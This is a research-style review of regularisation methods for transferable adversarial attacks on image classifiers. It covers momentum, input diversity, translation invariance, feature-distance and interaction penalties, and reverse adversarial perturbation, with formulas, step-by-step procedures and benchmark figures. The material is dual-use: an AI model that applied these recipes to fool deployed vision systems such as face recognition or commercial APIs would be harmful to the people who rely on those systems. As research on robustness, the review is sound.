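# Regularisation against substitute-model overfitting in transferable adversarial attacks

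## Substitute models, transfer and overfitting

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In computer vision the input is an image, and the alteration may be noise too faint for people to notice or a conspicuous printed patch. Such attacks threaten systems that recognise faces, detect pedestrians or steer robots. Researchers also use them to measure how robust a model is.

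In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. The gradients make the attack easy because they give the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the model's error. Attackers seldom have this access to deployed systems. They can instead use a transfer attack, in which they build the image using a substitute model they can inspect and then present it to the target model. Under the threat model in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker sends the target no queries while building the image. Many papers call the substitute the "surrogate" or "source" and the target the "victim".

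Transferability is how often an attack built on the substitute also works on targets that were not used to build it. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, measure it as a fooling rate, the share of images fooling the substitute that also fool the target. Other papers divide by the number of all attacked images, whether or not they fooled the substitute, so that every attack has the same denominator.

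Attacks transfer because models that learn the same task end up with similar boundaries between classes. The boundaries are not identical, so an attack can exploit a weakness that only the substitute has, which researchers call overfitting to the substitute. *LRS* (2023), a paper on smoothing the substitute, describes the resulting images as trapped in the substitute's "exclusive blind spots". A regulariser is a penalty, constraint or source of randomness that the attacker adds to make the attack generalise across models.

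### Two optimisation problems

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label and $f_s$ the substitute. The loss $J$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. For a norm-bounded perturbation $\delta$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; J\big(f_s(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. The attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$, which is commonly 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

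An adversarial patch reverses those terms. Let $m$ be a binary mask of the same size as the image, with ones inside the patch region and zeros elsewhere, and let $p$ hold the patch's pixel values. The problem becomes

$$\max_{p}\; J\big(f_s((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le p\le 1 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Outside the region the photograph stays as it was. Inside it, each pixel can take any colour. For a patch that has to work on many photographs, the attacker maximises the average of this loss over images and over positions, sizes and lighting.

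Both problems as written are untargeted, since any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label and minimises the loss with respect to that label.

### One step, many steps and momentum

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves the norm-bounded problem in a single step. Close to $x$ the loss is roughly linear in the perturbation. Under a per-pixel limit, the largest increase in a linear function comes from moving every pixel the full distance $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. Writing $J(x,y)$ for the substitute's loss on image $x$,

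$$x^{adv}=x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes $T$ smaller steps of size $\alpha=\epsilon/T$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_\epsilon\big\{x_t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big\}.$$

Clipping moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit. An attacker can use the same kind of update to optimise a patch. The mask sets the gradient to zero outside the patch region, and the attacker clips pixel values to the range of valid colours instead of to within $\epsilon$ of the original.

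Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier gradients. In their method, MI-FGSM, each new gradient joins a running total $g$, and the attacker follows the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_\epsilon\big\{x_t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

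The division puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. At $\mu=0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM. At $\mu=1$, where transfer peaked in the paper's tests, $g$ is the sum of all normalised gradients so far.

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) benchmarked all three attacks by running them on one substitute, the convolutional classifier ResNet-50, and testing the images on seven other classifiers and five defences. The paper's averages (30.3%, 27.7% and 38.3%) include the substitute's own score. The averages in the table below exclude it.

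| Attack | ResNet-50 (white-box success) | Seven other classifiers | Five defences | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.5% | 28.9% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 19.6% | 24.6% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 34.3% | 31.5% | 33.1% |

Going from one step to ten doubles white-box success but lowers transfer by seven points. The drop appears to be only 2.6 points if the average includes the substitute. Most of the drop occurs on the undefended classifiers. The three attacks perform almost equally against the adversarially trained classifier, which its developers trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to attack, scoring 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6%.

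Dong and colleagues had explained the same pattern in 2017. In their account, FGSM relies too heavily on a linear approximation and "underfits" the substitute. I-FGSM climbs greedily to a poor local maximum, often in a region of the image space that only this model misclassifies, and "overfits". Momentum steadies the climb and helps carry the image past such regions. In support, they found that successive updates point in more similar directions in MI-FGSM than in I-FGSM. They also suggested that because steadier steps cancel each other less, they produce a larger total perturbation under the same per-pixel limit. Some of momentum's gain may therefore come from a larger perturbation rather than from less overfitting.

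### Random resizing and shifted images

Two further changes to the gradient appear in most later attacks. One is from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), who adapted data augmentation from model training in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. At each step, with probability $p$, the attacker resizes the current image to a random size, pads it randomly with zeros and takes the gradient through the result. With Inception-v3 as the substitute and Inception-v4 as the target, this raised I-FGSM's transfer rate from 14.8% to 35.5%. Momentum alone reached 36.6% and the two together 63.9%, with white-box success at 99.9% throughout. The value of $p$ controls the strength of the effect. At $p=1$ the attacker transforms the image at every step, and Xie and colleagues found that transfer then tends to be much higher and white-box success lower, as expected of a regulariser.

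Translation invariance started from an observation about defences. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, mapped the image regions on which different models rely. Ordinary classifiers looked at much the same regions, while defended models looked elsewhere. They therefore maximised a weighted sum of the loss over copies of the image shifted by up to $k$ pixels in each direction. Done directly, with $k=10$, that takes 441 gradients per step. But a convolutional network responds almost identically to slightly shifted inputs, so the gradient at a shifted copy is close to the gradient at the original. The whole sum then reduces to one gradient convolved with a small kernel $W$ that holds the weights:

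$$\nabla_x\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,J(T_{ij}(x),y)\;\approx\; W*\nabla_x J(x,y).$$

Here $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ and $j$ pixels. In practice the attacker blurs the gradient before taking its sign.

The benefit depends on the target. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which adds each technique to MI-FGSM, input diversity raises the average success rate over the twelve targets from 33.1% to 45.6%, while translation invariance raises it only to 33.9%. Translation invariance raises success against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a generative model, from 13.3% to 32.3%, but lowers it against Swin, an undefended transformer, from 28.1% to 19.0%.

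### The analogy with training a model

The term "overfitting" comes from model training, and the momentum paper ends by comparing finding an adversarial example to training a model. The perturbation's pixels correspond to the weights, the substitutes to the training data, and transfer to an unseen target to generalisation. Techniques that help trained models generalise, such as momentum or more data, should then help attacks transfer.

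Using more substitute models, which play the role of training data here, improves transfer. When Dong and colleagues ran plain I-FGSM on three substitutes at once, 72.1% of the resulting images fooled the held-out Inception-v3, compared with 37.8% for the best of the three substitutes alone.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned the analogy into mathematics. Suppose that models, with parameters $\theta$, come from some distribution. An adversarial image $x'$ has a population risk, its average loss over that whole distribution, and an empirical risk, its average loss over the $N$ substitutes in hand:

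$$L_P(x')=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[J(f_\theta(x'),y)\big],\qquad L_E(x')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(f_{\theta_i}(x'),y).$$

The attacker wants a high $L_P$ but can only maximise $L_E$. If $x^*$ is the allowed image with the highest population risk, the transferability error of $x'$ is $L_P(x^*)-L_P(x')$, and

$$L_P(x^*)-L_P(x')\;\le\;2\,\sup_{z}\,\big|L_P(z)-L_E(z)\big| .$$

The factor of two arises because the two risks can differ at both $x^*$ and $x'$. Since $x'$ maximises $L_E$, the ideal image $x^*$ can outperform it by at most the sum of those two differences. Yao and colleagues then bound the difference between the risks. Their bound tightens as the number of substitutes grows and loosens when the substitutes are more complex or depend more on one another.

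The analogy is weakest when the attacker has only one substitute, which is often the case. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives the attacker 150,528 numbers to tune, and tuning them against one model resembles fitting a large network to a single training example. With $N=1$, a bound that improves with $N$ guarantees very little. Several substitutes are not independent samples either, because their developers train them on similar data for similar tasks. Yao and colleagues needed special tools to avoid assuming independence.

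Targets also need not come from the same distribution as the substitutes. The substitutes are public models trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, whereas a target may be a closed commercial system or a classifier behind an image-cleaning defence. The main theorem of Yao and colleagues assumes a shared distribution, though they discuss an extension to differing ones. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) has a separate term for the discrepancy between substitutes and targets. This discrepancy is like a shift between training and test data, which can badly reduce a model's accuracy even if the model has not overfitted.

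### Telling overfitting from mere difference

A gap between white-box success and transfer is weak evidence of overfitting, although papers often cite it as proof. The gap appears in almost every experiment, because an image that crosses one model's boundary need not cross a different model's, however the attacker found it. The size of the gap can also be misleading. In the benchmark, FGSM underfits but still has a gap of 20.5 points between ResNet-50 and the other twelve models, while MI-FGSM has a gap of 66.8 points and transfers better.

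Better evidence of overfitting comes from holding both models fixed and letting the attacker optimise for longer or search a larger space. If transfer then falls while success on the substitute holds or rises, a difference between the models cannot explain the fall. I-FGSM shows this pattern in the benchmark between one step and ten. In the momentum paper, I-FGSM's transfer also declined gradually as the number of steps rose from one to ten, while MI-FGSM's stayed high.

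Longer optimisation does not always reduce transfer, however, and the fall from one step to ten is a poor predictor of results at three hundred. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports success rates for targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to another classifier, DenseNet-121, at 10, 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps. Plain I-FGSM levelled off after 100 steps, with rates of 0.9%, 5.3%, 5.0%, 5.5% and 4.5%. With momentum, translation invariance and input diversity as regularisers, the rate kept rising, from 16.3% to 66.9%, 71.4%, 73.4% and 74.9%.

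Other results for attacks with the same three additions agree. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports targeted success rates of 31.4% after 20 steps, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300 for one pair of models. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) found an average gain of 6.9% from 50 steps instead of 10 for untargeted attacks on undefended models. Yao and colleagues found that transfer rose steadily over 20 steps of MI-FGSM on ensembles of small networks.

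*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates*, however, warns that MI-FGSM and related attacks gain nothing from extra steps and that too many reduce transfer. Against six commercial models that take both images and text, the attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) averaged 69.5% at 100 steps and 85.5% at 300. The average fell to 82.5% at 400 steps, with lower scores on all six models, then rose to 84.5% at 500, which looks more like a plateau than a collapse. Whether more steps cause overfitting seems to depend on the attack's other components, so a step count is hard to interpret without knowing which regularisers were used.

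Evidence on the size of the search space is also mixed. For norm-bounded attacks, Dong and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ from 1 to 40 and found that transfer grew roughly in line with it, even for I-FGSM, which also took more steps at each larger limit. A larger limit gives the attacker more room to overfit but also allows a stronger perturbation, which had the larger effect here. By contrast, the 2021 case for patch-specific regularisers rests on face-recognition patches that transferred worse when larger changes were allowed.

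### Where a regulariser can act

An attacker can change the loss or the update rule, for example by using momentum, input diversity or translation invariance, or by adding penalty terms that discourage certain kinds of solution.

The attacker can also restrict the set of allowed perturbations. The limit $\epsilon$ is a crude restriction because it treats all patterns of the same size alike. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that iterative attacks, even within this limit, drift away from the region of image space that natural photographs occupy, and that models share less structure outside it. A manifold constraint keeps the attacker closer to that region by allowing only images that a pre-trained generative model can produce. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds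 on this idea with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

The remaining option is to change the substitute by smoothing it, retraining it or averaging several. *LRS* smooths the substitute, on the grounds that this gives it steadier gradients and flatter optima, and so leaves fewer model-specific weaknesses for the attack to overfit to.

A regulariser that corrects overfitting on one substitute can reduce transfer from another. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) used MI-FGSM to attack four ImageNet classifiers from an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained substitute. Transfer was 44.0% from the ordinary substitute and 76.0% from the adversarially trained one. Adding input diversity at every step raised the first figure to 58.6% but lowered the second to 65.7%. As a candidate explanation, they propose that random resizing pushes the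 gradient off course by a similar amount on both models, but also averages away gradient noise, of which the adversarially trained model has little. The effect nearly vanished on CIFAR-100, which has much smaller images.

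## Penalising cooperation between perturbed pixels

Zhou, Hou and colleagues introduced an early attack with extra terms in its loss in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2018). Two years later, a group centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University proposed a penalty based on a general theory of transfer, in which a perturbation overfits when its parts depend on one another to work.

### Feature distance and smoothness

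The 2018 attack, TAP, looks for an image $\tilde x$ within the usual per-pixel limit that maximises

$$J\big(f_s(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{d}\big\|T(L_d(x))-T(L_d(\tilde x))\big\|_2+\eta\sum_i\big|\big(w*(\tilde x-x)\big)_i\big| .$$

The first term is the ordinary attack loss. The second rewards moving the features of the attacked image away from those of the clean one, where $L_d(x)$ is the feature map that layer $d$ of the substitute computes from the image $x$. The function $T$ replaces each value with the square root of its magnitude, keeping the sign, so that a few very large activations do not dominate the distance.

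Zhou and colleagues expected this term to help for two reasons. First, the gradient of the final loss can become extremely small on its way back through a deep network, whereas a loss measured at intermediate layers gives a usable gradient within a few steps. This reason concerns ease of optimisation, not overfitting. Second, a large change in the features tends to produce a large change in the output.

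The third term rewards smoothness. The filter $w$ replaces each pixel of the perturbation with the average over its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. This average is $\epsilon$ if all nine pixels change by $+\epsilon$, but only $\epsilon/9$ in magnitude if they alternate between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ in a chessboard pattern. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, and Zhou and colleagues argue that convolutional networks learn filters that reflect this and average out fine-grained noise layer by layer. A smooth perturbation should survive that averaging in any such network. The term also grows with the size of the perturbation, so, like momentum, it may help partly by using more of the allowed change.

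The paper reports recognition accuracy, the share of attacked images that a model still classifies correctly, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, accuracy on Inception-v4 was 67.7% under I-FGSM, 47.3% under MI-FGSM and 22.1% under TAP. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the substitute, TAP and MI-FGSM tied at 33.2%. With VGG-16, TAP did slightly worse than I-FGSM, at 28.1% against 24.5%. Zhou and colleagues point out that VGG-16 has few layers and much larger gradients, which left TAP little to improve. This suggests that much of TAP's advantage elsewhere came from better gradients.

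Removing one term at a time showed that the two have different effects. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, feature distance alone greatly strengthened the attack on ordinary models, including the substitute, but barely helped against adversarially trained ones. Smoothness alone strengthened the attack on all four adversarially trained models and weakened it on the substitute. Only the smoothness term showed the trade-off expected of a regulariser, with lower white-box success and better transfer, though it slightly reduced transfer to Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2.

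The argument about convolutional filters also implies that TAP should help less against transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, TAP fooled the convolutional VGG-16 on 93.4% of images, compared with 57.9% for MI-FGSM. Against the transformer ViT, the rates were 15.2% for TAP and 14.5% for MI-FGSM.

Later attacks used other forms of the feature term. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) used a single layer, instead of summing over all of them, to fine-tune an adversarial image that another attack had already produced.

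### Measuring cooperation

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, started from game theory. They treated the parts of a perturbation as players in a team and the damage to the model as the team's reward. For a set $S$ of perturbed regions, the reward is the margin

$$v(S)=\max_{y'\neq y}h_{y'}\big(x+\delta^{(S)}\big)-h_y\big(x+\delta^{(S)}\big),$$

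where $h$ gives the substitute's raw score for each class and $\delta^{(S)}$ keeps the perturbation inside $S$ and sets it to zero elsewhere. The margin is negative while the correct class leads, and the attack succeeds once it is positive.

The Shapley value of a region is its average contribution to the reward over all orders in which the regions could join the team. The Shapley interaction between regions $i$ and $j$ is the value they have as a single player that is always wholly present or wholly absent, minus the values each has when the other is missing. This works out as a weighted average, over sets $S$ of other regions, of

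$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S).$$

Suppose an image has only two regions, A and B. On the clean image the correct class leads by 4 points, so $v(\varnothing)=-4$. Perturbing A alone gives $-3$, perturbing B alone gives $-2.5$, and perturbing both gives $+1$, which fools the model. The separate perturbations raise $v$ by 1 and 1.5 points, a total of 2.5, while perturbing both regions together raises it by 5. The interaction is therefore $5-2.5=2.5$, half of the total increase.

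A second perturbation could reach the same $+1$ with each region adding 2.5 points by itself, so the interaction is zero. White-box success is the same for both perturbations. But if a target model responds to A in the same way and does not respond to B, the first perturbation keeps 1 of its 5 points and the second keeps 2.5. Wang, Ren and colleagues see large interactions as a sign of overfitting for this kind of reason. The parts form a pattern tuned to the substitute, which fails if the target does not respond to one of the parts.

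### The penalty and its cost

Their interaction-reduced attack subtracts the average interaction from the attack loss:

$$\max_\delta\; J\big(f_s(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[I_{ij}(\delta)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

They set $\lambda$ to 1 for ResNet substitutes and 2 for the others. The penalty is signed, so the attacker gains by making interactions negative, which means that regions partly duplicate each other's effect.

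Computing one interaction exactly requires every subset of the other regions, and the number of subsets doubles with each region added. The average over all pairs is much cheaper, because most terms cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[I_{ij}(\delta)\big]=\frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[v(\Omega)-v(\Omega\setminus\{i\})-v(\{i\})+v(\varnothing)\big],$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of all $n$ regions. The attacker now needs only two partial perturbations per region, one with that region removed and one with everything else removed. For single pixel values this would still take about 300,000 evaluations at each step, so Wang, Ren and colleagues divided the image into a 16-by-16 grid. They then drew 32 random groups of 32 cells per step and treated each group as one region. That leaves 64 partial perturbations to evaluate, in addition to the full one.

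The sampled penalty has a simpler interpretation. Suppose the attacker also uses the margin $v$ as the attack loss and sets $\lambda=1$. The two $v(\Omega)$ terms cancel, and apart from a constant the objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[v(\Omega\setminus B_k)+v(B_k)\big],$$

where $B_1,\dots,B_K$ are the random groups. The attacker is then maximising the damage done by random pieces of the perturbation, each without the rest. This is close to the random transformations of input diversity, and any gain might come from averaging gradients over many varied inputs, whether or not interactions are what matters.

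### What the 2020 paper proved and measured

The theory began with the contrast between one step and many. Near the clean image, the interaction between pixels $a$ and $b$ is approximately $\delta_a H_{ab}\delta_b$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A single large step gives a perturbation $\alpha m g$, with $g$ the gradient, $\alpha$ the step size and $m$ the number of steps it replaces. Taking the $m$ steps separately gives approximately

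$$\alpha m\,g+\frac{\alpha^2m(m-1)}{2}\,Hg .$$

The extra term appears because each new gradient depends on the changes already made, so later steps favour pixel changes that reinforce earlier ones. Wang, Ren and colleagues show that, under their approximations, this makes the average interaction at least as large as it is for the single step.

The result depends on those approximations. It describes raw gradient steps without the sign operation or clipping that real attacks use, and it matches the sizes of the two perturbations only roughly. It also drops higher powers of $H$ because the entries of $H$ are small, but a large matrix with small entries can still have large powers. If all entries of a 150,528-by-150,528 matrix were 0.01, the entries of its square would be about 15. The measurements give the result better support. On ImageNet images, with perturbation sizes held equal, multi-step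 attacks on a ResNet and a DenseNet tended to produce larger interactions than single-step attacks or random noise.

In 2020, Wang, Ren and colleagues empirically found a negative correlation between interaction and transfer. They built perturbations on two ResNets and two DenseNets and transferred them from each family to the other. They varied the form and weight of a penalty on perturbation size, stopped every attack at the same overall size, and plotted average interaction on the substitute against average damage to the target. Each point was a setting averaged over all the test images, so the plots cannot show whether images with lower interactions transfer better within a setting, or whether something else that changed between settings caused the correlation.

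The penalty is a more direct test because the attacker changes the interaction deliberately. The attacks ran for 100 steps with $\epsilon=16/255$. To avoid disadvantaging methods that peak early, Wang, Ren and colleagues scored each image at the step that worked best on the other images against the same target. An attacker without access to the target could not choose the step this way. The table gives success rates with ResNet-34 as the substitute. Its last column averages the paper's results for all seven undefended targets.

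| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Seven targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 66.6% | 29.4% | 23.9% | 43.7% |
| Momentum | 78.3% | 46.5% | 35.3% | 55.5% |
| Interaction penalty | 85.4% | 56.4% | 49.1% | 68.8% |
| Noise-averaged gradients | 89.0% | 56.8% | 48.9% | 70.2% |
| Skip gradient method | 92.4% | 65.3% | 53.6% | 74.1% |
| Skip gradient method and interaction penalty | 95.4% | 68.6% | 62.5% | 78.6% |
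| All of the additions above | 96.5% | 76.7% | 69.8% | 84.0% |

The noise-averaged attack averages gradients over copies of the image with random noise added. The skip gradient method gives more weight to gradients that travel through a ResNet's shortcut connections. The penalty raised the plain attack's success rate by 25 points but the skip gradient method's by only 4.5. The smaller gain is consistent with the penalty and the skip gradient method both reducing cooperation between perturbed pixels, although gains also shrink as success rates rise.

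The penalty improved transfer from every single-model substitute. When the attack used an ensemble of three models, the penalty had the effect a regulariser should have, lowering success against one member, ResNet-152, from 99.9% to 94.1% while raising success against the unseen Inception-ResNet-v2 from 59.1% to 78.4%.

Wang, Ren and colleagues also dropped the classification loss and minimised the interaction alone. The resulting perturbations still transferred moderately well, and better than random noise. But the interaction is computed from the margin, and minimising it favours pieces of the perturbation that push the model away from the correct label, so some success would be expected even if interactions play no special role.

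### Twelve methods and one mechanism

If interactions cause overfitting, other successful methods should also reduce them. Wang, Ren and colleagues proved that noise averaging and a modified form of momentum do so, under approximations similar to those above, but wrote that a proof for every form of momentum "is still a challenge". Their argument for the skip gradient method was indirect. They said it resembles dropout, which an earlier paper had shown to weaken interactions.

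They measured interactions for two of these methods, which allows a rough check on whether less interaction means more transfer. The averages in the table below cover all the undefended targets tested with each substitute.

| Substitute | Interaction, plain attack | Interaction, skip gradient | Interaction, noise averaging | Transfer, skip gradient | Transfer, noise averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
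| ResNet-34 | 0.422 | −0.012 | 0.097 | 74.1% | 70.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.926 | 0.037 | 0.270 | 72.3% | 72.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.909 | 0.395 | 0.242 | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.784 | 0.308 | 0.137 | 79.3% | 80.1% |

The method with the lower interaction transferred better from three of the four substitutes, though by less than a point from DenseNet-201. From ResNet-152 the two methods were level, even though noise averaging left seven times as much interaction. Interaction seems somewhat related to transfer, but two methods on four networks are a small sample.

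Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, acknowledged that the 2020 version of the argument had not proved the negative correlation and set out to prove it. Their proof again compares single-step and multi-step attacks, showing that multi-step attacks produce larger interactions and transfer less well. They argue that the connection arises because different networks may rank different wrong classes second, so an attack that pushes an image towards the substitute's runner-up may push it in an unhelpful direction on the target.

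Interactions also differ in order, which is the number of other perturbed regions present when a pair of regions cooperates. High-order interactions account for most of the attack's effect on the substitute model, but they transfer less well than low-order ones.

They then argue that twelve existing methods all reduce interactions. These include momentum, noise added to the image, dropout inside the substitute, several attacks on intermediate features, and an adversarially trained substitute. The other three of the fifteen methods in their survey of earlier work are input diversity, translation invariance and the skip gradient method.

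A shared property of successful methods is weak evidence of a shared cause. The twelve methods were chosen because they improve transfer, so anything that usually accompanies transfer would appear in all of them. The proof has a similar problem, because showing that multi-step attacks have both larger interactions and poorer transfer does not establish that one causes the other. Multi-step attacks with momentum are also an exception to this pattern, since ten steps of MI-FGSM transfer better than one step of FGSM.

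The benefit could instead come from a flatter loss, which is hard to separate from less cooperation. In the approximation used for the 2020 proofs, the sum of $\delta_aH_{ab}\delta_b$ over all pairs of pixels equals the curvature of the loss along the perturbation, apart from the diagonal terms. A method that smooths the loss will therefore lower this sum whichever explanation is correct.

The size of an interaction also depends on the reward. The 2020 paper uses the margin, while Zhang and colleagues use the increase in classification loss. In the two-region example, the second perturbation has zero interaction when measured by the margin. But with two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, $\log(1+e^{v})$, its interaction is $1.313-0.201-0.201+0.018\approx0.93$. A claim that a method reduces interactions therefore has to specify the reward.

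Predictions made from the theory in advance support it better. Zhang and colleagues identified components of earlier attacks that sometimes increase interactions, revised them, and found that transfer usually improved. This result is harder to explain as a by-product of choosing methods already known to work.

### The 2026 re-test

In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, adding the interaction penalty to MI-FGSM makes almost no difference. The thirteen scores with the penalty average 38.4% (the paper prints 36.9%), compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM alone. Excluding the substitute's own score, the averages are 33.3% with the penalty and 33.1% without it. The scores differ by at most 1.5 points on any target, which could be chance with 1,000 images. By contrast, in the 2020 paper, the penalty without momentum beat momentum by 13 points when ResNet-34 was the substitute.

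The benchmark's substitute, ResNet-50, is unlikely to explain this, since the penalty had worked on both a smaller and a larger ResNet. Other settings differ more. The benchmark runs 10 steps instead of 100, which may leave little overfitting for the penalty to correct. Its baseline attack also already uses momentum. In theory, momentum itself lowers interactions, and if so, less remains for the penalty to remove. The 2020 paper never tested the penalty with momentum alone, only in the combination of all four techniques.

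A third possibility is that the penalty was too weak to affect the images. The interaction penalty barely changed any score, as would happen if the perturbations had hardly changed, whereas translation invariance produced gains on some targets that nearly cancelled its losses on others. Wang, Ge and colleagues refer readers to their published code for the hyperparameters and report no interaction measurements, so their result does not show whether the penalty reduced interactions without improving transfer or never reduced them.

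The first of those outcomes would count against the theory, and the second only against this version of the attack. Either way, the large gains of 2020 do not carry over to a standard ten-step attack with momentum. The patch-wise iterative attack, from the list of twelve, does better under the same protocol with much less computation. It passes any change beyond a pixel's limit on to its neighbours, and averages 40.2% over the twelve targets other than the substitute.

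## Seeking perturbations that survive small changes

A flatter loss could explain why methods that reduce cooperation between pixels transfer well. Several attacks since 2022 search directly for a flat maximum, which is a perturbation whose attack loss stays high when the perturbation changes slightly. The premise is that the loss will then also stay high when the model changes.

### Why a flat maximum might transfer

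Research on training suggests that models tend to generalise better if small changes to their weights barely raise the training loss. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison of 40 complexity measures in which a measure of sharpness correlated best with generalisation. By the analogy between attacks and training, an image at a flat maximum, where small changes to the image barely lower the loss, should transfer better.

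Suppose that the target's loss surface is a slightly shifted copy of the substitute's. Let $u$ be the distance the attacker moves along one direction in image space, and let the substitute's loss be

$$J_s(u)=10\,e^{-(u/0.2)^2}+8\,e^{-(u-3)^2}.$$

This curve has a sharp peak of height 10 at $u=0$ and a flat peak of height 8 at $u=3$. An attacker who maximises only the substitute's loss chooses the sharp peak. If the target's loss is the same curve moved 0.4 to the right, the loss at $u=0$ falls from 10 to $10e^{-4}\approx0.18$, while the loss at $u=3$ falls only from 8 to $8e^{-0.16}\approx6.8$. The flat peak therefore gives a far stronger attack on the target, despite its lower loss on the substitute.

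The result depends on the target having a peak near $u=3$ and on the size of the shift. If the target's curve moves by less than about 0.096, the sharp peak still gives the higher loss. The usual illustration compares a substitute with a copy whose parameters have changed slightly. But a real target may be a transformer when the substitute is a convolutional network, and their loss surfaces may differ by more than a small shift.

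Flatness also helps only where the attack loss is high. A photograph that a model classifies correctly and confidently can lie in a very flat region where the attack loss is low everywhere. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) makes this point and describes flattening the loss surface while preserving the maximum as a significant challenge.

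### Reverse adversarial perturbation

In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, Qin, Fan and colleagues had the attacker maximise the lowest loss in a neighbourhood instead of the loss at one point. For an untargeted attack, the objective of their method, RAP, is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\epsilon_n}\;J\big(f_s(x+\delta+n),\,y\big).$$

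The second perturbation, $n$, is "reverse" because it works against the attack. Each step of the optimisation has three parts:

1. Starting from $n=0$, the attacker takes several signed gradient steps that lower the loss, keeping every pixel of $n$ within $\epsilon_n$.
2. The attacker computes the gradient at the weakened image $x+\delta+n$.
3. The attacker uses that gradient to update $x+\delta$, leaves $n$ out, and clips the result to the usual limit.

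In the one-dimensional example with $\epsilon_n=0.4$, the lowest loss near the sharp peak is 0.18 and the lowest near the flat peak is 6.8, so the attacker picks the flat peak. With $\epsilon_n=0.05$, the lowest losses are 9.4 and 8.0, so the attacker picks the sharp peak. The attacker has to choose $\epsilon_n$ without knowing how far the target's surface differs from the substitute's.

Qin and colleagues set $\epsilon_n$ to 16/255 in most experiments, with inner steps of 2/255, so each outer step takes eight inner gradients and one outer gradient. They found that RAP lagged slightly behind the attack it extends in the early iterations, then overtook it. They reasoned that searching for an image's worst neighbour helps little when the image barely fools the substitute. They therefore ran an ordinary attack for the first 100 of 400 steps and then switched on the inner search, for a total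 of about 2,800 gradients per image.

Plots of the substitute's loss along random directions showed that RAP found flatter regions than the attacks it extended. Qin and colleagues report a 22% improvement over the comparison method when using RAP for targeted attacks on Google's Cloud Vision service.

But the max-min objective cannot fully explain these gains. The limit on $n$ is usually as large as the limit on the attack, so $n=-\delta$ is allowed and restores the clean image. If the attacker solved the inner problem exactly, no perturbation could score higher than the clean image. RAP's benefit at this setting must therefore come from the directions that a few approximate inner steps produce.

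### Penalising the size of the gradient

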